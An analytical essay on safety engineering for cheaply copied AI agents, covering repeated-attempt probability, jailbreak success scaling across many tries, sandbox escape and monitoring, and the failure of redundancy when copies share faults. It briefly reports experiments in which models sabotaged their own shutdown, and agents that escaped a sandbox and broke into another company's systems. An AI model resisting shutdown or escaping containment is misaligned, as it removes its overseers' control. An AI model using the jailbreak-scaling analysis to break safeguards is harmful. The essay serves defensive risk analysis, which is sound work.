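# Safety engineering when AI agents can be copied and run in parallel cheaply

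## What changes when an agent can be copied

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads documents, runs code, calls other programs and chooses its next step based on the results. Safety engineering is the practice of designing systems so that errors, breakdowns and attacks do little harm. Many of its methods come from fields such as aviation, power generation and banking, where a pilot, a reactor or a burglar is scarce and hard to replace. But an operator who has one AI agent can start thousands more without any further training, and some protections that work well against a single actor work badly against many copies.

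### What copies share and where they differ

An AI agent is built around a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers at great expense, but afterwards anyone with the file and suitable hardware can cheaply run as many copies as they like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisation-wide harm, contrasts this with educating a second human expert, and adds that every running copy still uses computation, memory and energy.

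An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. The context is the text the model works from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the documents it has opened. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, defines an instance similarly, as the running software and model together with their particular state, memory and history. A copied agent therefore becomes a new instance, and its state, memory and history diverge from its parent's.

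All instances of one model have the same weights and therefore the same training. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that every server loads the same unchanging file and runs exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Instances often also share a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that many products consist of a model plus a scaffold.

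How much two copies have in common depends on what the operator copied. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on how to tell agents apart, lists three possibilities: the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the whole conversation up to that point. Copies that share only the weights have the same abilities but unrelated jobs. If the operator copies the conversation too, both copies also start with the same record of what has happened so far.

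Two instances of a model with identical contexts can still produce different text, because the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The instances may differ after a few words, and one may solve a problem on which the other gets stuck. This randomness is the main reason to give the same model the same task more than once.

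### Terms for attack and defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. A prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or email. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

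One defence is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent acts, to keep its code from reaching the outside world. Sandboxes can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of theirs in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. Another defence is a monitor, a system (often a model) that reads what agents do and raises alarms.

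### What a three-try lock takes for granted

A four-digit bank card PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but the card makes up for this weakness by locking after three wrong tries. *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* (Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson) describes this limit as standard practice. Three guesses at a randomly chosen PIN succeed 0.03% of the time. Much of this protection, though, comes from facts about thieves rather than from the card itself.

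One such fact is that each try takes time. The limit applies to each card, so a thief who runs out of guesses can steal another wallet. Customers also often choose dates as their PINs. Bonneau and colleagues estimate that a competent thief who guesses from the victim's date of birth, which nearly everyone carries on some document, will get a usable card once in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets. Banks can tolerate this partly because stealing 18 wallets is slow and risky. Now suppose the targets are online accounts with the same three-try limit, and the attacker has a list of 10,000 of them. Ten thousand instances of an agent can each try one account in the same hour. Even if every PIN were random, they would get into about three accounts.

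Copying the thief does not help against a single card, however, because the counter adds up wrong PINs no matter who types them. (Cash machines and shop payments use separate counters, though, so a thief with the right card reader usually gets six guesses.) A limit on the target works much better against copied attackers than a limit on each attacker, provided that the attackers cannot move on to another target.

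The lock also relies on failures leaving traces. Three wrong PINs produce a blocked card and an entry in the bank's records, and a thief who keeps failing in one neighbourhood soon forms a pattern. Ten thousand instances that fail three times each leave far more traces in total, but these are spread over 10,000 accounts, and on each account they look like a customer forgetting a PIN. The instances may also be gone by the time anyone looks. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented case in which investigators trace an unauthorised network connection to a group of small agents that stopped running months earlier. Software can keep far better records than a street thief leaves behind, but somebody has to store those records and read them together.

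Copying could also weaken deterrence. The risk of arrest keeps most people from trying to use a stolen card at a cash machine. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty deters only when it falls on whatever holds the goal. They imagine twin sisters who are content if either one gets her way. If one is punished while the other succeeds, neither has a reason to stop. Instances that pursue one shared goal would be in the same position, since the others would still pursue it after any one of them was ended.

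It is less clear whether present models behave like this. The article cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which models sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. The existence of other copies thus seems to affect how some models act, though a few staged tests cannot establish how much. This uncertainty matters little when a human attacker directs the agents, because the attacker stays at home and loses only a few dollars of computing. An expendable instance is one whose loss does almost no harm to its operator or its group.

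A bank also assumes that one identity is one person. It checks who a customer is before issuing a card, then treats whoever uses the card as that customer. Online services make a similar assumption about accounts when they set a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may make in a given time. But Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. Counting accounts can therefore mislead in either direction, since one operator may control hundreds of accounts and one account may run a hundred instances. The same article mentions Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single job. The scarce resource is whatever the service requires to open an account, such as a working payment card, so a rate limit is only as strong as that requirement.

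The last assumption is that different people make different mistakes. A bank relies on this when it expects that no single guessed PIN will open every card. People's choices still overlap more than one would hope. Bonneau and colleagues found that 1234 made up 4.3% of 204,508 unlock codes that an iPhone developer had collected. Copied agents can be far more uniform. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on one model started together on building a game, and 18 of them (60%) named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. This was nearly a worst case, because the agents had the same model and the same start. Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more, but still to resemble one another much more than people would in the same situation.

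Uniform mistakes matter because many safety arrangements rely on a second check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines defence-in-depth as layers of independent safeguards, so that when one fails the others still hold. If one instance of a model writes a program and another instance reviews it, the review may not be independent, because the reviewer may well miss exactly what the writer missed.

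### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had run throughout, they would have done about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. The actual total is lower because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

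The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent. These figures are rough because the agents ran on a stronger internal model whose costs OpenAI has not published. Ten thousand agents are beyond most budgets, but running a hundred for the same length of time would cost around $65,000, which many small companies and criminal groups can afford.

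OpenAI also deliberately gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof, and urged them to explore different approaches. Later it shared the most useful findings from each group with the others. Nobody ran the same search with fewer agents, so we don't know how many of the 10,000 were needed. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours had been enough for a related problem about fluids without viscosity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, since their outputs may overlap and their coordination may fail.

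### Four effects, for either side

Copying has four effects that matter for safety: more attempts, more occasions for rare failures, shared faults, and cheap loss of instances.

Running many copies of an agent allows more attempts, which helps anyone who needs to succeed only once. OpenAI warns that AI attackers will work faster, at larger scale and with better coordination than human ones. But a system's owner can also use many agents to find and fix its flaws first. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents that could share findings on a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Agents working separately had found 21, but they used about a quarter of the computing and searched a narrower area. Within that area, the two methods did about equally well for the computing they used. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each search found flaws that the other missed.

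Running many copies of an agent makes rare failures frequent, even without an attacker. If a fault appears in one task out of 10,000, an operator whose single agent does ten tasks a day will wait almost three years, on average, to see it, while an operator with 10,000 such agents will see it about ten times a day. Scale also helps a developer, who can run 100,000 trial tasks before release and find the fault while it can do no damage. It helps with monitoring too, because a large group of intruding agents has many more chances to make a mistake that exposes the group.

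Copies of an agent share its faults, so a jailbreak that works on one instance will probably work on others with the same weights and similar instructions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a hypothetical fleet of coding agents built on one model to show that a bad update affects the whole fleet at once, and that adding more agents does not average out the harm. In that analysis, it does help to remove the permission to take destructive actions or to restrict which agents have it. The similarity between copies also helps defenders, because one correction to the model can reach every instance. An attacker's agents are alike too, so a decoy that fools one of them has a good chance of fooling the rest.

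When an agent can be copied, losing one instance matters little. An attacker can abandon the instances that a defender blocks and continue with the rest, and a defender can stop an instance on weak evidence. An airline cannot ground a pilot over every minor doubt, but an operator running 10,000 agents can stop one that behaves oddly and give its task to a new copy. More is lost if the stopped instance had built up a long context, because a new copy of the weights starts without it. The operator can save that context and load it into the replacement, but if a prompt injection caused the odd behaviour, the replacement will receive the hostile instructions too.

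## The theory of repeated attempts

An attacker who can replace a lost instance for a few cents can afford to fail many times. An attempt here is one complete try at a task or an attack, by the same instance or a new one. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, elementary probability shows how much extra attempts raise the chance of success.

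### The chance and the cost of one success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Anything else means at least one success, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001), a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 3,000 attempts do so 95% of the time. Success is not certain in 1,000 attempts, even though they average one success, because some batches contain two or three and others contain none.

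When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product np, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker can therefore offset it by making ten times as many attempts.

Whether an attacker can afford to keep trying until an attempt succeeds depends on the cost of each attempt, c, and its probability of success, p. The attacker always makes the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back where they started. The expected number of attempts E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p and the expected cost per success is c/p. At p = 0.001, an attack that takes $50 of human labour per attempt has an expected cost of $50,000 per success. If an agent can make the same attempt for 10 cents, the expected cost falls to $100.

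*TRACE* (2026), a method for testing models with attacks that run over several turns of conversation, estimates the effort needed per successful attack by dividing the average effort per target by the share of attacks that succeed. It then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defence. A ratio of 5 would mean that each success takes five times as much effort against the defended model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates how many attacks a criminal group must make to get about 12 paid ransoms a year. If 10% of its attacks work and 30% of those victims pay, 3% of attacks bring in money, so the group needs 400 attacks a year. An AI tool that doubled the technical success rate would cut that to 200.

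c/p is an average, and individual attackers can pay much more. At p = 0.001, 37% of them would still have no success after 1,000 attempts. Running attempts in parallel can also cost more, because the attacker can't save money by stopping at the first success. Launching 3,000 instances together at 10 cents each costs $300 and gives a 95% chance of at least one success, in the time that one attempt takes.

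### Retrying one stage at a time

Many attacks have several stages, such as finding a flaw, getting into a machine, stealing a password and using it to reach a second machine. Suppose an attack has ten stages and each works half the time. A single run through all ten succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. With five complete runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 0.5%.

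Now suppose the intruder can try each stage up to five times. A stage fails only if all five tries fail, which happens 1 time in 32, so each stage succeeds 96.9% of the time. The intruder gets through all ten stages about 73% of the time. Coin tosses show the same effect. Getting ten heads in a row takes 2,046 tosses on average, but getting ten heads in total takes only 20, because a tail doesn't cancel earlier heads.

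*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), an article on why agents fail at long tasks in unpredictable online environments, gives the general formula. A chain of k steps succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − δ)^r]^k, where δ is the chance of success on each try and r is the number of tries per step. Ding and Wang argue that retries do not rescue long chains, because time, cost and rate limits keep r small, and because a fixed total number of tries has to cover more steps as the chain grows. If each try has a 50% chance of success, 50 tries spread evenly over 25 steps allow two per step, and the chain succeeds only 0.08% of the time. But this assumes that the agent divides up its tries in advance. If it moves on as soon as a step succeeds and uses the leftover tries on later steps, it needs only 25 successes in 50 tries, and its chance is 56%.

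This depends on progress surviving a failure. A stolen password still works after the instance that stole it has stopped, and an operator can save an agent's files and context and start five new instances from that point. If each failure sends the intruder back to the beginning, the odds return to 1 in 1,024. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by destroying saved progress, for instance by making passwords expire quickly or regularly rebuilding machines from a clean copy. By comparison, reducing the success rate of each try from 50% to 40% at every stage lowers the intruder's overall chance only from 73% to 45%.

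The figure of 50% per stage also assumes that a stage is equally hard wherever it occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same artificial task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the shared first steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. An operator who gives each stage to a fresh instance with a short context might therefore benefit from easier stages as well as from the chance to retry them, although one artificial task is weak evidence about real attacks.

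### When some targets are weaker than others

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats a long task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need for the task, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data cannot establish this, because a risk that is constant within each task but much higher for some tasks than others would produce the same kind of curve when averaged over all tasks.

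An average success rate can also mislead when attacks are repeated. If every attempt has a 5% chance of breaking its target, 100 attempts on each target will break about 99.4% of them. But if the 5% is an average over some very weak targets and many strong ones, the attacker breaks the weak ones early and is left with the strong ones.

The Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, is a common way to describe such a spread. The density of targets at each value of p is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and the average of p is α/(α + β). α determines how many targets are nearly immune. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero.

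Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this distribution for jailbreaks. A target with success chance p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. To average this over all targets, one multiplies it by the Beta density and integrates. The extra factor simply turns β into β + N, so the answer is a ratio of two known constants:

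share of targets unbroken after N attempts = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α). Writing ASR@N for attack success within N attempts, the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, this gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

This is a power law, so each time N grows tenfold, the unbroken share shrinks by the same factor. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, the average chance is 5% and the constant in the first bracket is about 3.04. After 100 attempts the unbroken share is 3.04 divided by 10, or about 30%, so the attacker has broken about 70% of the targets, compared with 99.4% if every target had the same 5% chance.

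| Attempts on each target | All targets at 5% | Beta spread, exact formula | Beta spread, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | no meaningful value |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71% | 70% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 97% | 97% |

The power law is badly wrong at ten attempts because it holds only when N is much larger than β. Feng and colleagues correct for this by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which brings the figure for ten attempts back to 31%.

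It is easier to see why progress slows down by following a single target. After N failures, the chance that the next attempt on it succeeds is α/(α + β + N). In the example this starts at 5% and is down to 0.45% after 100 failures. Nothing about the target has changed; the failures are evidence that it was a strong one all along. Breaking 95% of the targets takes about 3,700 attempts on each, and breaking 99% takes more than 90,000. If all targets stood at 5%, 59 and 90 attempts would be enough. A smaller α makes this slower still. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows fast when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.)

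Because of this spread, the expected number of attempts also depends on whether the attacker switches targets. An attacker who tries each target once succeeds 5% of the time, or once every 20 attempts on average. If the attacker instead picks a target at random and keeps trying it until the attack succeeds, the expected number of attempts is infinite when α is 1 or less, because nearly immune targets raise the average without limit. So a system can take very many attempts to break for someone who wants one particular account, but few for someone who will take any account.

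### How well the curve predicts

Before Feng and colleagues wrote, other researchers had found power laws in repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks. The basic formula predicts a much faster, exponential fall in the chance that every attempt at a given problem fails. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the results differed. They studied small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and jailbreak attempts on larger models with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Failure on each problem or request did fall exponentially, but the average followed a power law because a few items had such low success rates that they still failed after thousands of attempts.

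Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, for large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of items near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. This explains why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception in the jailbreak data. It was jailbroken on every request within the budget, so it had no group of requests with p near 0, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

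The paper offers two guesses about why so many test sets have the right spread of difficulty. Test builders choose items that are neither too easy nor too hard, and researchers are more likely to write about a neat pattern. If so, the exponent depends partly on how test builders chose the requests, and a defender shouldn't expect it to hold for real attackers' requests.

Within a fixed set of requests, though, the Beta model predicts well. Feng and colleagues tested their method, SABER, by making 100 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests and predicting the share for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, for 12 combinations of attack, model and automatic judge. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6 points in the worst case. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12 points because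 it assigns no chance of success to a request if all 100 attempts failed.

The version of SABER that did best uses the Beta fit only to estimate α. It multiplies the share of requests that have not succeeded after n attempts by (n/N)^α to estimate the share that will still not have succeeded after N. It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case it predicted that 95% of the requests would succeed within 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. In another it predicted 381, and the true number was 320. These are good results for a small test, but the predictions extrapolate at most tenfold, and the two models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

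Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with a similar model. They checked predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem and found that the usual method, drawing a straight line through the early points on a logarithmic plot, did worse than their model. The points reuse the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the early slope can differ from the eventual one. Kazdan and colleagues also recommend that testers use most of their budget on items where no attempt has succeeded yet, because learning whether attempts on an easy item succeed 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects the forecast for thousands of attempts.

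### The dispute over exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that stronger attacks can bend the curve. They added strings of odd-looking words, which a search procedure had chosen for their effect, to harmful requests. Without these strings, attack success grew along a power law. With them, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave way much faster, with an unbroken share after k attempts of roughly

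C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

The last factor is exponential, and μ depends on the safest request in the population. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request occasionally gets a harmful answer, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, if every target has at least a 1% chance of being broken per attempt, at most 0.004% of targets can still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, compared with nearly 10% in the Beta example. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law under the same kind of attack, so Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

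Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts that the bend is a real property of models. Any finite test set contains one hardest request. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve follows that request alone, and the chance that a single request resists every attempt always falls exponentially. Biroli ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests and then recalculated the curve for random subsets. The bend came later in larger subsets, as one would expect if the test set caused it. This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but his attack mostly added random noise inside small open models. Nobody has yet shown that a larger set of requests would also delay the bend that Halder and colleagues saw.

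Biroli also questions the power law. In his data the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of settling. He gets a better fit by assuming that the requests' resistance follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer nearly immune requests than the Beta model does. When he fitted both models to 100 attempts and extended them to 10,000, his model's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one language model and nearly 2 for another. His main automatic judge was poor, since people agreed that only 14% of the answers it flagged were harmful, but his model also did better than the Beta model with a stricter judge.

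Both objections mean that a power law fitted to a few attempts can make a model look safer against thousands of attempts than it is. SABER's forecasts held up in its own tests when they extrapolated to ten times as many attempts as were measured, but a defender has much less reason to trust a forecast for a hundred times as many.

### What a clean test record allows

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to accidents. Let p be the chance that an agent fails dangerously in one run. If a developer runs n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately p = 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends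 the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

Three thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would have one accident every five years on average, and an operator who runs a million instances would have about 1,000 failures. The true number may well be zero. To be confident that a million runs would produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Even if the rate were exactly one in a million, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million runs.

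The rule also gives a minimum expected cost for attacks that have not worked so far. If p is at most 3/n, the expected cost per success, c/p, is at least nc/3. A tester who spends $300 on failed attempts has therefore shown only that this kind of attack costs at least $100 per success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by the cost of breaking them, uses the same bound. When its testers find no jailbreak that works across requests, it reports a minimum price instead of calling the model unbreakable, though a more skilled attacker could still pay less.

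Running many copies of an agent makes large tests easy, but the number of runs can overstate the evidence. Suppose a developer runs 30 tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. The 3,000 runs provide only 30 independent observations for estimating how many other tasks might cause trouble. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of tasks could still be dangerous.

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that the model would produce the bad behaviour in response to each test query, even if it never does so in the test. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so the method can use 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability likely to occur among 100,000 queries in deployment. The forecasts still vary with the choice of test queries,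 and extrapolation can't account for a kind of query that the developer didn't think to include.

### When attempts are not independent

Identical attempts add nothing if the software is fully deterministic, because the same input always produces the same answer. But most services draw words at random, and Feng and colleagues note that real systems vary a little between runs anyway. An attacker can also change the wording, though changes that are too small produce near-duplicates, and *AI Security Leaderboard* corrects its cost estimates for these. Retries from one saved context are also alike, because they all start with the same mistakes.

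Real agents repeat their successes and failures on a task more than simple models predict. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs each agent several times on the same task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This can happen without one run influencing another, because some tasks may be much harder for an agent than their length suggests, as in the Beta model. Whatever the cause, an agent that has failed a task several times will probably fail it again, even if it does well on similar tasks.

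Repeated attempts can also succeed more often when instances divide the work or learn from failures. If 10,000 instances each guess a random four-digit PIN on a device with no lockout, there is a 63% chance that at least one is right, since many guess the same numbers. If they divide the list among themselves, one is certain to be right. Learning from failures can help even more. Suppose an attack starts with a 0.1% chance of success and each failure reveals enough to add 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then 99.5%, compared with 9.5% for 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each.

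Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude from their method any agent that reflects on its mistakes, repairs code after seeing an error message or adjusts a jailbreak after a refusal. Capable agents routinely do all of these things, so a forecast that assumes independent attempts can greatly underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from earlier ones. It can also overestimate that success, because defenders can learn from failed attacks too and fix the flaw before later attempts.

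## The theory of spare and expendable copies

Dependence between attempts can help or hinder an attacker, but it nearly always hurts a defender who relies on spare copies. Redundancy means giving one job to several components so that the system survives if one fails. Cheap copying seems to make this protection almost free. It also makes each copy expendable, which weakens penalties but makes it easier to switch off a suspect copy and start a new one.

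### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose three components answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and all three with probability 0.05³. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.7% of the time, roughly one-seventh as often as a single component. With five components, the error rate drops to 0.12%.

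A common-cause failure happens when several components fail at once from a shared cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives the example of two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous pressure because solids have plugged the tap that feeds them. A third sensor on that tap would miss it too. The slides distinguish the root cause (the solids) from the coupling factor (the shared tap), and an engineer can address either. The coupling factors listed in the slides include the same design, software, procedures and location. Instances of one model in one scaffold share nearly all of these factors.

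The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, quantifies the effect of shared failures. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. If each of three components is wrong 5% of the time and half of those failures are shared, all three fail together 2.5% of the time. Each also has a 2.5% chance of failing alone, and a majority vote reduces the error from these separate failures to about 0.2%. The total is about 2.7%, nearly four times the rate if all failures were independent.

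| Components voting | No shared failures | 10% shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Adding components can't push the error rate below the rate of errors they share. For industrial equipment, a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β, the fraction of failures that are shared, between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of component and the precautions taken. The checklist gives points for separation and diversity, and identical copies of a program would get few of them.

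Some systems compare answers instead of voting. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. If two independent components are each wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. They disagree 9.5% of the time, and each disagreement stops the system. If half of their failures are shared, both are wrong 2.6% of the time and no alarm sounds. Comparison also requires a safe state for the system to enter when the components disagree. A railway can turn its signals red, and an operator can hold an agent's payment until a person has looked at it.

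### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software does not wear out, but identical copies contain identical bugs. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

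Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a trusted reference program.

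The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Common backgrounds at one university do not explain this, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blame this on a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry, and they found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults.

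About half of the faults involved two or more programs, possibly because testing catches unusual slips more easily than misunderstandings that programmers share. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

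*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failing programs contained the same mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

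Voting still helped, but it removed individual programs' mistakes and left a shared one in place. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the first figure, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The published counts fit a group of 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 cases, which is exactly how many times the worst trio failed. The vote gets those cases wrong whenever at least two of the three programs come from that group, as they do in about 31% of possible trios.

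### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can be written quite separately and still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. One program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs both fail on it with probability

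E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any spread in difficulty makes joint failure more likely than that. The same reasoning applies to jailbreak targets of unequal strength, except that here the spread hurts the defender.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each of them, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails 0.5% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.25% of the time, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. A majority vote of three programs also fails 0.5% of the time, so it is no better than one program. If 80% of programs fail on each hard input, a single program fails 0.8% of the time and the vote fails 0.9% of the time, because the programs that are wrong usually outvote those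 that are right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the majority approaches the share of cases in which shared conditions make a voter more likely to be wrong than right.

Littlewood and Miller replied in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) that developers can do more than keep teams apart. They can force diversity by making teams use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, a program from each fails on the same input with probability

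E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair fails together even less often than independent programs would. Such methods are hard to find. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that debugging may make versions less diverse while making each one more reliable.

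An operator can't easily confirm that two components are independent enough. If each fails once in 10,000 cases, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 million. By the rule of three, it takes 300 million tests without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the real joint failure rate is no higher. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

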